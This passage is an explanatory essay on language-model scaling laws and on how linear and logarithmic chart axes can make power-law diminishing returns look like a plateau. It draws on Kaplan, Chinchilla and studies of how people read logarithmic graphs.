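# Logarithmic compute axes and the misreading of power-law returns as an AI plateau

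## Loss, compute and power laws

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates how well a model predicts text to the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to large collections of training runs and use them to plan larger runs. The formulas are nearly always power laws, in which multiplying the computation by ten cuts the reducible part of the prediction error by a fixed percentage. Progress therefore continues as long as the computation keeps multiplying, and each further cut of the same percentage takes about ten times as much computation as the one before.

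People draw opposite conclusions from that fact. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that performance "improves smoothly and predictably" with scale. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, likewise argues that the laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord is much more pessimistic. According to *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a LessWrong post, he argues that the laws are "actually pretty bad" and that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next models speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale.

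The split reappeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the chart as evidence that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is still improving models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also described a huge recent leap, but before it "little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2", models almost three years apart. The chart plots error against date, and Raschka wanted to see it plotted against computation instead. He has a point, because when only dates are shown, a flat stretch could mean either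 that returns were poor or that OpenAI added little computation in those years.

### What loss measures

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Raschka's example, "I really like chocolate", the model takes the first three words and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The model's penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39. The penalty would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01 and zero at 1. The loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) is the average penalty over all the tokens of a test text, so a lower loss is better.

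The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, which is easy to average.

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information in another unit. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent. The label "log-perplexity" on a chart refers to the quantity plotted and doesn't indicate whether the axis is logarithmic. Both axes of such a chart can be linear.

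Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens by the same program, called a tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenizer to rescale the loss by an overall factor. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a similar concern about OpenAI's record, because OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the figures may not correct for the change.

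### Compute and logarithmic axes

Compute, in this literature, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For training there is a handy estimate. When a model reads a token, each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

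C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes out at about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Logarithmic axes make numbers this large easier to plot. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 10^23 is 23. On an ordinary (linear) axis, equal distances represent equal amounts added, so if the axis runs from zero to 10^24 FLOP, every training run below 10^22 FLOP sits in the leftmost one per cent of the chart. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the tenfold step from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP is as wide as the step from 10^23 to 10^24, although the second covers a thousand times as much compute.

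A log-compute chart has a logarithmic compute axis and a linear vertical axis. If the vertical axis is also logarithmic, the chart is a log-log chart. A log-log chart of loss shows the logarithm of a quantity whose formula already includes a logarithm.

### The two founding formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. For models of the best size for their compute budget, they fitted

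L ∝ C^(−0.050)

where L is the loss and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The power, 0.050, is the scaling exponent. A tenfold step multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so a loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, then 2.38. The relation held over eight tenfold steps of compute.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right because text is partly unpredictable, and they wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". They had not yet seen any sign of flattening, and they left a minimum loss out of the formula.

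Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in. From over 400 models trained at DeepMind they fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss floor, which no amount of compute can lower. The term with N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Their sum is the excess loss, which scaling can reduce.

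The formula has no C in it, but a compute exponent follows from it in a few lines. With a fixed budget, N × D is fixed, so raising N by one per cent means cutting D by about one per cent. That shrinks the model penalty by 0.34 per cent of itself and raises the data penalty by 0.28 per cent of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel. The penalties therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, which requires N^0.34 to grow in step with D^0.28. Since N × D is also proportional to C, N must grow as C^(0.28/0.62), or C^0.45, and D as C^(0.34/0.62), or C^0.55. Putting N back into its own penalty gives C^(−0.45 × 0.34), and D gives the same power:

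L − 1.69 ∝ C^(−0.154), where 0.154 = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28)

A tenfold step multiplies the excess loss by 0.70, a cut of 30 per cent.

Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 applies to the whole loss, and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 applies only to the part above the floor, so comparing them directly doesn't show that returns to compute are three times better than people first thought. On the Chinchilla formula, a 1% increase in compute lowers the whole loss by about 0.154% multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. When that share is about a third, the loss falls by about 0.05%, as it does with Kaplan's exponent.

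The two papers did disagree about how to divide compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each by roughly 3.2 times. They traced part of the gap to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training nears its end. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all models, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

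Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the Chinchilla numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart, refitted the formula and got a floor of 1.82, with exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. By the derivation above, the compute exponent becomes 0.178, and a tenfold step cuts the excess loss by 34 per cent instead of 30. They found that the original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 per cent at typical sizes. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team later confirmed. The new fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter instead of about 70, which matches the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

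The form of the equation is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of coupling model size and data. On one collection of runs, the hybrid explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 95.4 per cent for the Chinchilla form. The third decimal of any of these exponents is therefore not very reliable, but the exponent for the excess loss has stayed small across the refits, between 0.15 and 0.18.

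### Four curves that people call "levelling off"

People arguing about an AI plateau often confuse four kinds of curve. The table gives made-up but typical figures for the improvement from each of five successive tenfold increases in compute.

| Curve | Gain from each tenfold step | Does improvement stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Power law falling to a floor (excess loss starts at 1.00, exponent 0.154) | 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 | Never, but the total gain cannot exceed 1.00 |
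| Logarithmic growth (a score in points) | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Never, and there is no limit |
| S-curve with a ceiling (a test score starting at 5%) | 12, 28, 31, 16, 5 | Never quite, but the score cannot pass 100% |
| True plateau (excess loss starts at 1.00) | 0.30, 0.21, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

Loss follows the power law, at least over the range researchers have measured. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, stress that an exponent describes one family of models over the fitted range, and that the curve may be flat on either side of it. A floor on the loss also bends the line on a log-log chart.

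Logarithmic growth is easy to confuse with a power law whose exponent is small. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 89 per cent as much as the one before, which is very hard to distinguish from equal gains over two or three steps. Over many more steps the two diverge, because a loss that kept falling by equal amounts would eventually drop below its floor and then below zero.

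S-curves appear mostly in benchmark scores, which level off because a test has a maximum score. A model that answers 98 per cent of the questions correctly can gain at most two more percentage points, however much its loss falls.

True plateaus do occur, most clearly when one ingredient is held fixed. When Kaplan and colleagues kept a small dataset and enlarged the model, performance stopped improving and the model began to overfit, learning quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Zhao and Ren show the reverse case in Pythia, a family of openly released models, where the small models level off as training tokens accumulate while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving. In both plateaus, added compute brings almost no improvement. The remedy is more data for the large model or more parameters for the small one, though the extra data may not be available.

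### Diminishing returns are not a plateau

Every power law of this kind has diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of compute improves the result by less than the one before. Dwyer (2026) notes in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* that improvements continue while the marginal gain shrinks. With an exponent of 0.154, the gain from one extra FLOP falls as C^(−1.154), so after a tenfold increase in compute, an extra FLOP improves the result by about a fourteenth as much as before. The formulas already imply that each tenfold step brings a smaller gain than the previous one, so a developer who observes this has learned nothing new.

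A plateau occurs when more compute brings no further improvement, or far less than the established power law predicts. Detecting one requires stating the prediction in advance. If the excess loss is 0.50, for example, the Chinchilla exponent predicts that it will fall to 0.35 after a tenfold increase in compute. A measured excess loss of 0.35 would match the diminishing returns that the law predicts, while 0.49 from a well-run training run would be good evidence of a plateau. Either result can look flat on a chart with a linear compute axis.

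The test becomes unreliable as the loss nears its floor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Once the excess loss is down to about 0.07, a 30 per cent cut is about the same size as that variation, so a single new run is not enough to distinguish a plateau from continued power-law improvement.

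## One curve on linear, log-compute and log-log axes

A loss curve can follow its power law exactly and still look finished on one chart and healthy on another. An illustrative curve makes this easier to see. Let the excess loss be 1.0 at 10^20 FLOP and let it fall with the Chinchilla exponent:

excess loss = (C / 10^20)^(−0.154)

The numbers are invented but realistic. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives an excess loss of about 0.9 at 10^20 FLOP, provided the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. A slightly larger exponent would also be realistic. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed the exponent at 1/6 and matched the best runs in the Chinchilla data almost perfectly. With that exponent, the curve below would end at 0.10 instead of 0.12.

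| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Fall since the row above | Position on a linear axis ending at 10^26 | Position on a logarithmic axis | Share of the visible fall already over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | – | 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.001% | 17% | 34% |
| 10^22 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.01% | 33% | 58% |
| 10^23 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.1% | 50% | 74% |
| 10^24 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1% | 67% | 86% |
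| 10^25 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 10^26 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute, at any point on the curve.

### The linear axis

Suppose someone prints this curve 20 centimetres wide with a linear compute axis. The mark for 10^25 FLOP is two centimetres from the left edge, the mark for 10^24 is two millimetres away, and the mark for 10^23 is a fifth of a millimetre away. The first three of the six tenfold steps, and 74 per cent of the fall in excess loss, therefore fit within the thickness of a pen line. By the two-centimetre mark, 94 per cent of the fall is over. Across the other 18 centimetres, the excess loss falls only from 0.17 to 0.12. The curve looks like a sheer drop beside the vertical axis followed by a long, nearly level stretch.

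That level stretch isn't evidence that the gains have stopped, because it would appear wherever the axis ended. A reader commenting on the online publication Obsolete took it for a plateau, writing that some OpenAI charts of capability against compute, which have a logarithmic horizontal axis, show "massive plateauing of capability" when redrawn on a "more normal linear scale". The reader was right that each tenfold increase in compute on those charts brings only a small gain.

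### Why the bend moves with the axis

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let the linear axis run from zero to some largest compute M, and let x be the distance along it as a fraction of its width, so that C = xM. For any power law with exponent α and constant A,

excess loss = A × (xM)^(−α) = (A × M^(−α)) × x^(−α)

The part in brackets is the excess loss at the right-hand edge, a single number for the whole chart. Changing M changes that number and the labels on the vertical axis, but not the curve's shape, which is x^(−α). With the exponent of 0.154, the curve is 1.43 times as high a tenth of the way along the axis as it is at the right-hand edge, and 2.03 times as high a hundredth of the way along. Those ratios are the same whether the axis ends at 10^23 or at 10^26.

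The example curve falls from 1.00 to 0.35 between 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP, and from 0.35 to 0.12 between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. When each range is charted on linear axes, 78 per cent of the visible fall occurs in the first tenth of the compute axis. If the bend is defined as the point where the curve passes through 45 degrees on a square chart, it is at about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP on the first chart and about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times further out, on the second. The bend's position depends on the range plotted, and nothing about the returns to compute changes at either point.

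The argument assumes that the vertical axis fits the data, as it does by default in most plotting software. If both charts instead have a vertical axis from 0 to 1, the later one will look flatter overall, and that difference is real because the later gains are smaller in absolute terms. On linear axes, a loss floor raises the curve without changing its shape.

If such a chart had been redrawn on a linear compute axis for each new GPT model, the curve would have seemed to have just flattened every time. Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-2 is therefore 1.3 per cent of the way along an axis that ends at GPT-3, and GPT-3 is 1.5 per cent of the way along one that ends at GPT-4. In 2020, GPT-3 would have been at the far end of a long level stretch. By 2023, it would have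 been at the bottom of the steep initial drop, with GPT-4 at the far end. On the example curve, the excess loss at those three amounts of compute is 0.57, 0.29 and 0.15, so it roughly halves each time.

Power laws are unusual in this respect. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves that no other probability distribution looks the same at every scale, and the algebra works for any smooth positive curve. Suppose that stretching the horizontal axis by a factor b only ever multiplies the curve by some number g(b):

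p(bx) = g(b) × p(x) for every b

Setting x = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Differentiating both sides with respect to b, and then setting b = 1, leaves

x × p′(x) = (p′(1)/p(1)) × p(x)

A power law is the only curve on which a one per cent increase in x always changes p by the same percentage. If the vertical axis can be shifted as well as stretched, two more kinds of curve qualify: a power law with a constant added, such as a loss with its floor, and logarithmic growth, where a score gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in x. When such a score is plotted on a linear axis over six tenfold increases, five-sixths of its rise occurs in the first tenth of the axis. This also explains the "plateauing" in the Obsolete comment, provided the lines on OpenAI's charts really were straight.

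A curve that does saturate, by contrast, bends near the same amount of compute however long the axis is. Suppose the excess loss were e^(−C/10^22), which bends near 10^22 FLOP. On an axis that ends at 10^21 FLOP, the bend is out of view and the curve is a nearly straight line from 1.00 to 0.90. On an axis that ends at 10^23, the curve drops to 0.37 a tenth of the way along and has practically reached zero by the middle.

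A reader who suspects that a curve has flattened can check by deleting the most recent points and shortening the axis to fit the rest. If the bend moves to a lower number of FLOP along with the end of the axis, the axis produced it. If the bend stays at the same number of FLOP, something probably did change there. The check needs data spanning several tenfold increases in compute, and a handful of noisy points won't be conclusive either way.

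### The log-compute axis

On a log-compute chart, the seven rows of the table are evenly spaced. Half the visible fall occurs in roughly the first 27 per cent of the axis, compared with within the first 0.005 per cent on the linear axis. The curve still flattens, because each step brings a fall 30 per cent smaller than the one before, but all six steps are visible.

Readers can no longer see at a glance how much compute each step takes. The last step is as wide as the first, but it takes 100,000 times as much compute and removes about a sixth as much loss. That is roughly 590,000 times as much compute per unit of loss removed.

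Ord objects to this kind of chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), where he proposes the name "log-x chart" because he finds the technical terms, linear-log and log-linear, impossible to keep apart. He compares it with the familiar chart of Moore's law, which plots transistor counts on a logarithmic vertical axis against years. A straight line on that chart represents exponential growth, so the chart understates the progress. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic and measures a cost, a straight line means that each equal gain in results multiplies the cost by the same factor, so the chart makes the technology look better than it is. Ord adds that such charts are rare in science and that people mostly need them when the output is very insensitive to the input. He is right about the visual effect, but whether the returns are as poor as he concludes depends on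 what a given cut in loss is worth.

The labels on a logarithmic axis can affect whether readers notice the scale. They can show the amounts themselves, as 10^20, 10^21 and so on, or only the exponents, 20 to 26, with the word "log" in the axis title, and the curve is identical either way. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales*, a lesson from a teaching site on misleading data, prefers the full powers of ten because readers can hardly miss them, while a reader who overlooks the word "log" will take the second version for an ordinary linear chart. On the example curve, that reader would think compute had risen by 30 per cent, from 20 to 26, when it had risen a millionfold.

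A logarithmic compute axis can also produce the opposite illusion, a sudden take-off. A test score might grow in proportion to compute, from 0.4 per cent at 10^24 FLOP to 4 per cent at 10^25 and 40 per cent at 10^26. On linear axes this is a straight line through the origin. On a log-compute chart that starts at 10^20 and ends at 10^26, the score looks nearly flat for the first two-thirds of the width, rises slightly, and then makes 90 per cent of its gain in the last sixth.

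This matters for claims of emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability in models above a certain size, because such claims usually rest on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. The better-known dispute is about scoring. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced part of the suddenness to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Wei replied that all-or-nothing success is what counts in real use, and that it's hard to know in advance which smoother measure would have predicted it. The logarithmic axis also makes growth look sudden, and comparing ratios can test for this effect. If ten times the compute gives ten times the score, the growth is proportional and the take-off comes from the axis. If it gives a hundred times the score, say from 0.4 to 40 per cent, the curve is steep on a linear axis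 as well, so the logarithmic axis can't be the whole explanation.

The Obsolete commenter thought that the emergence charts of 2022 would also show plateaus on a linear compute axis. That is true for a score that rises more slowly than compute. A score that rises in proportion to compute gives a straight line, and one that rises faster curves upward.

### The log-log axis

When the vertical axis is logarithmic too, the bend disappears altogether. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, gives the reason in one step. Subtract the floor from the loss, take logarithms of both sides of the power law, and what remains is the equation of a straight line:

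log(excess loss) = log A − α × log C

The base-ten logarithm of the example curve's excess loss is zero at 10^20 FLOP and falls by 0.154 with each tenfold increase in compute up to 10^26 FLOP, so the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. Researchers like this chart because people easily notice when points leave a straight line, so a true plateau would stand out. The chart is much less useful for judging how fast the loss falls.

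Plotting software normally cuts each axis to the range of the data and stretches it to fill the frame, which hides how steep a power law is on log-log axes. The example curve spans six powers of ten horizontally and a little over nine-tenths of one power of ten vertically, yet it runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. Over the same horizontal range, a curve with an exponent of 0.05 would only halve, from 1.0 to 0.5, and a curve with an exponent of 1 would fall a millionfold, from 1.0 to 0.000001. Both would also run from corner to corner, so a reader couldn't tell the three charts apart with the labels covered. If the software instead gave a power of ten the same length on both axes, the example line would slope at less than nine degrees and look almost level, and readers could mistake it for a plateau.

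Ord makes this complaint about the best-known charts in the field, the three panels in which Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against compute, data and model size. Because the axes have been "automatically clipped and rescaled", he writes in Forethought's essay, their slope reveals nothing beyond the fact that the relationship is some kind of power law. The information is in the printed numbers. On the compute panel the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10^(−7) to 10^(−1) in the chart's units, so halving the loss took a million times the compute. The exponent follows from the same four numbers:

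α = log(6/3) / log(10^(−1)/10^(−7)) = 0.301 / 6 = 0.05

This check takes half a minute on a log-log chart. It also helps to check whether the vertical axis shows the total loss or only the excess above the floor, because the two have different exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that even the Chinchilla data give an exponent of about 0.05 when fitted without a floor. If the vertical axis were clipped to the range of the data, the curve would fill the frame whichever quantity was plotted.

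Ord also redraws the compute panel on linear axes, moving compute to the vertical axis and putting accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss, on the horizontal axis. Because the exponent is 0.05, compute grows as accuracy^20, and the line that fell steadily in the original panel becomes a curve that rises steeply near the right-hand side.

The arithmetic is correct, and it's a useful corrective to the corner-to-corner line. But the redrawn curve is another power law on linear axes, so the point where it seems to take off also depends on where the axis ends, as the bend did. Nine-tenths of the way along any such chart, the required compute is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, of its value at the right-hand edge. If the chart stops at an accuracy of 0.33, required compute seems to shoot up at around 0.30; if it stops at 0.25, the rise seems to come at around 0.22. Each 1 per cent relative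 gain in accuracy required about 22 per cent more compute at every point on the curve, but a reader could come away thinking that scaling had needed little compute until recently and had suddenly become far more demanding.

### How people read logarithmic charts

Experiments suggest that many readers, including people who work with logarithmic charts, do not routinely account for the scale of the axes, which makes the choice of scale matter more.

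Menge, an ecologist, had noticed colleagues misinterpreting logarithmic graphs. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of the members of the Ecological Society of America, with 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each question was randomly shown with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. Overall, 93 per cent of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly, against 56 per cent for the log-log graphs. On one question, the scores were 86 per cent and 9 per cent. Ecologists made these errors despite having practice with logarithmic axes, which appeared in 22 per cent of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015.

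In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge describes a survey question that asked which of two animal populations changes more steeply with distance. On linear axes, most respondents saw that one population changed faster over short distances and the other over longer ones. On log-log axes, most picked the line with the steeper slope and wrongly said that it always changed faster. Menge adds that how well respondents understood logarithms was unrelated to their confidence with them, their age or their career stage. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee mistook an axis running from 1 to 100 metres for one running from 10 to 10^100 metres, so readers can misread a logarithmic axis even when its labels are powers of ten.

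It is easy to mistake a steeper line on a log-log scaling chart for a larger absolute drop in loss. If one family of models has an excess loss of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.154, and another has an excess loss of 0.1 and an exponent of 0.3, the second has the steeper line. But the next tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by 0.30 in the first family and only 0.05 in the second.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers printed case and death counts on logarithmic vertical axes every day, which prompted many similar experiments on the general public. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the same curve of total deaths, half of them on a linear vertical axis and half on a logarithmic one, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. In the linear group 84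 per cent answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent in the logarithmic group, which is worse than guessing. For a made-up disease, where news reports could not help, the paper's regression implies that 92 per cent would answer correctly with the linear axis and about 10 per cent with the logarithmic one. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, according to the team's own summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020).

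Most of these wrong answers seem to come from reading equal distances as equal amounts. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, randomly assigned 95 Lithuanian students to a linear or a logarithmic version of the same chart and asked them to read off a value. On the logarithmic axis, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. The correct answer was 300, but many in that group chose 500, as they would on a linear axis. Only 42 per cent of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 86 per cent of the linear group. Computer science students did no better than students of foreign languages. Heckler, Mikula and Rosenblatt (2013), in *Student accuracy in reading logarithmic plots*, had found that most of the engineering students they tested had various difficulties reading values from logarithmic graphs, and that students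 often mistook the scale for a linear one.

A logarithmic axis can still be the better choice for some purposes. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students which of two countries' paths a third country was likely to follow, and 96 per cent of those with the logarithmic chart answered correctly, compared with 60 per cent of those with the linear chart. When asked for a number, the students with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. In the experiment by Romano and colleagues, both groups guessed too high when predicting deaths a week later. The logarithmic group predicted 71,250 on average and the linear group 63,429, but the true figure was 54,256.

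Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also looked at predictions, with weaker results. In two studies, of 266 and 403 people, predictions from logarithmic charts were less accurate. But the preregistered tests found no significant difference, and the effect appeared only after the researchers changed how they handled outliers. Their defense of the change is reasonable, though this part of the evidence remains thin.

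Their findings on impressions are more robust. Across 891 people, those who saw logarithmic charts judged the epidemic to be growing more slowly and to be less dangerous, and this held under the registered analysis. In a smaller study of 265 people, average ratings of growth on a seven-point scale were 5.3 with the linear chart and 4.5 with the logarithmic one. Ratings of danger differed much less, at 5.85 and 5.67. Only 43 per cent of participants in the smaller study could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph after the researchers had explained it.

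It is less certain that these impressions change people's opinions. Romano and colleagues found that people who saw the logarithmic chart worried less about the health crisis, even though they predicted more deaths. They suspect that the flattening curve gave "the impression that we reached a plateau". But the effect is small and reaches the usual threshold of significance only when the analysis controls for other answers. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases*, found no effect. They showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart, and support for confinement and the expected date of returning to work were essentially the same in all three groups. They suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had already seen plenty of both kinds of chart. The choice of axis could likewise have little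 effect on people with settled views on AI.

None of these results transfers directly to charts of loss against compute. The pandemic experiments all put time on the horizontal axis and the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, where it makes rapid growth look modest. A log-compute chart puts the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, so the bias should run the other way, with readers underestimating how much compute progress takes. Menge's team tested log-log charts, the closest match to those of Kaplan and colleagues, but left out charts with a single logarithmic axis to keep the survey manageable.

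The misreading of distances probably does carry over, since it comes from how people read a logarithmic scale, whichever axis uses it. Someone who reads the midpoint between 100 and 1,000 deaths as 500 will presumably read the midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as about 5 × 10^25, when it is 3.2 × 10^25, and will think the last tenfold step used no more compute than the first. The difference that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found between reading values and predicting also fits the scaling case fairly well. A log-compute chart is poor for working out how much compute the last improvement took, but better than a linear chart for guessing what the next tenfold step will bring. On the example curve, that step would reduce the excess loss from 0.12 to 0.08, and a linear chart would need to be ten times as wide to show it.

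Explaining the axis helps somewhat. In another study, Ryan and Evers showed some of the 739 participants a video about logarithmic scales, less than two minutes long, before they saw the charts. The video reduced the gap in judged growth and danger but didn't close it. In the Vilnius experiment, a short lesson reduced the students' difficulties with both scales. The computer scientists had done no better than the linguists before the lesson, but they gained more from it.

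## Bends on log-log charts: loss floors, data limits and changes of slope

The example curve is straight on log-log axes only because the vertical axis shows the excess loss. What a developer measures is the total loss, floor included, and that is what the best-known charts plot. With a floor of 1.7, close to the 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula, the curve has these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss since the row above | Slope of the total-loss line |
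|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 2.70 | – | 0.057 |
| 10^21 | 0.70 | 2.40 | 11.1% | 0.045 |
| 10^22 | 0.49 | 2.19 | 8.7% | 0.035 |
| 10^23 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 6.7% | 0.026 |
| 10^24 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 5.0% | 0.019 |
| 10^25 | 0.17 | 1.87 | 3.7% | 0.014 |
| 10^26 | 0.12 | 1.82 | 2.7% | 0.010 |

A line on a log-log chart is straight only if every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. The excess loss falls this way, but the total loss doesn't, because it includes a fixed floor of 1.7, whose share of the total rises from 63 per cent to 93 per cent. The slope at any point is 0.154 times the share of the loss above the floor, so the line flattens as that share shrinks, although the power law itself hasn't changed. Subtracting 1.7 from every point makes the line straight again. Extending a straight line through the first two points of the total loss would predict a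 loss of 1.34 at 10^26 FLOP, where the curve gives 1.82. That straight line falls below the floor, which no model can do, just before 10^24 FLOP.

The loss has a floor because even a perfect predictor cannot always know the next token. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* splits cross-entropy into the entropy of the text, which measures this unpredictability, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence. For example, a model that correctly gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each for a fair coin still has a loss of 0.69.

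### Ord's reading of the Chinchilla curve

The Chinchilla paper plots loss against compute, with a grey curve for the best runs. In Forethought's essay, Ord points out that this curve isn't quite straight on log-log axes. Improvement therefore takes more compute than a power law would predict, which he calls "even worse scaling". The departure from a power law matters to him because computer scientists roughly count a problem as tractable when the required resources grow as a power of the target, and as intractable when they grow exponentially.

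He is right by his own measure, accuracy defined as one divided by the total loss. With a loss floor of 1.69, that accuracy can never exceed 0.59. As a model approaches 0.59, the compute required grows without limit, faster than any power of the accuracy. But the ceiling comes from the text, so even a perfect predictor would score 0.59, and any learning method that approached perfection gradually would show the same steep rise in compute.

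If accuracy is instead defined as one divided by the excess loss, the compute required grows as accuracy to the power of 6.5 (1/0.154), an ordinary though still very steep power law. The case against scaling therefore depends on the small exponent, which Ord criticises separately, and the bend adds nothing to it.

The bend matters to anyone who had extended Kaplan's straight line. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post from a few months after the Chinchilla paper, wrote both laws as functions of compute, with a few terms adjusted so that the curves could share a chart. Its formulas give losses of 2.64 for Kaplan and 2.61 for Chinchilla at 10^20 FLOP, 2.10 and 2.14 at 10^22, 1.66 and 1.91 at 10^24, and 1.32 and 1.80 at 10^26. The two laws would have been hard to tell apart between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, but they differ by almost half a unit of loss at 10^26, the scale of recent models.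 Kaplan's team had warned that the line must eventually flatten, so a loss above the line at 10^26 FLOP is not evidence that scaling has stopped working.

### How much the exponent depends on the fit

Nobody can measure the floor directly, so subtracting it requires an estimate. Researchers fit the floor and the exponent to the same training runs, and an error in one distorts the other. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that early fits that assumed a floor of zero produced biased exponents. Leaving the floor out also biases the exponent fitted to the Chinchilla data.

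*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed scaling studies and found that the equation, training setup and optimisation method all vary between studies, and that any of them can change a study's conclusions. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) has a section on how tricky fitting is in practice and includes a toy simulation. We can do a very simple exercise of this kind with the example curve because its true law is known.

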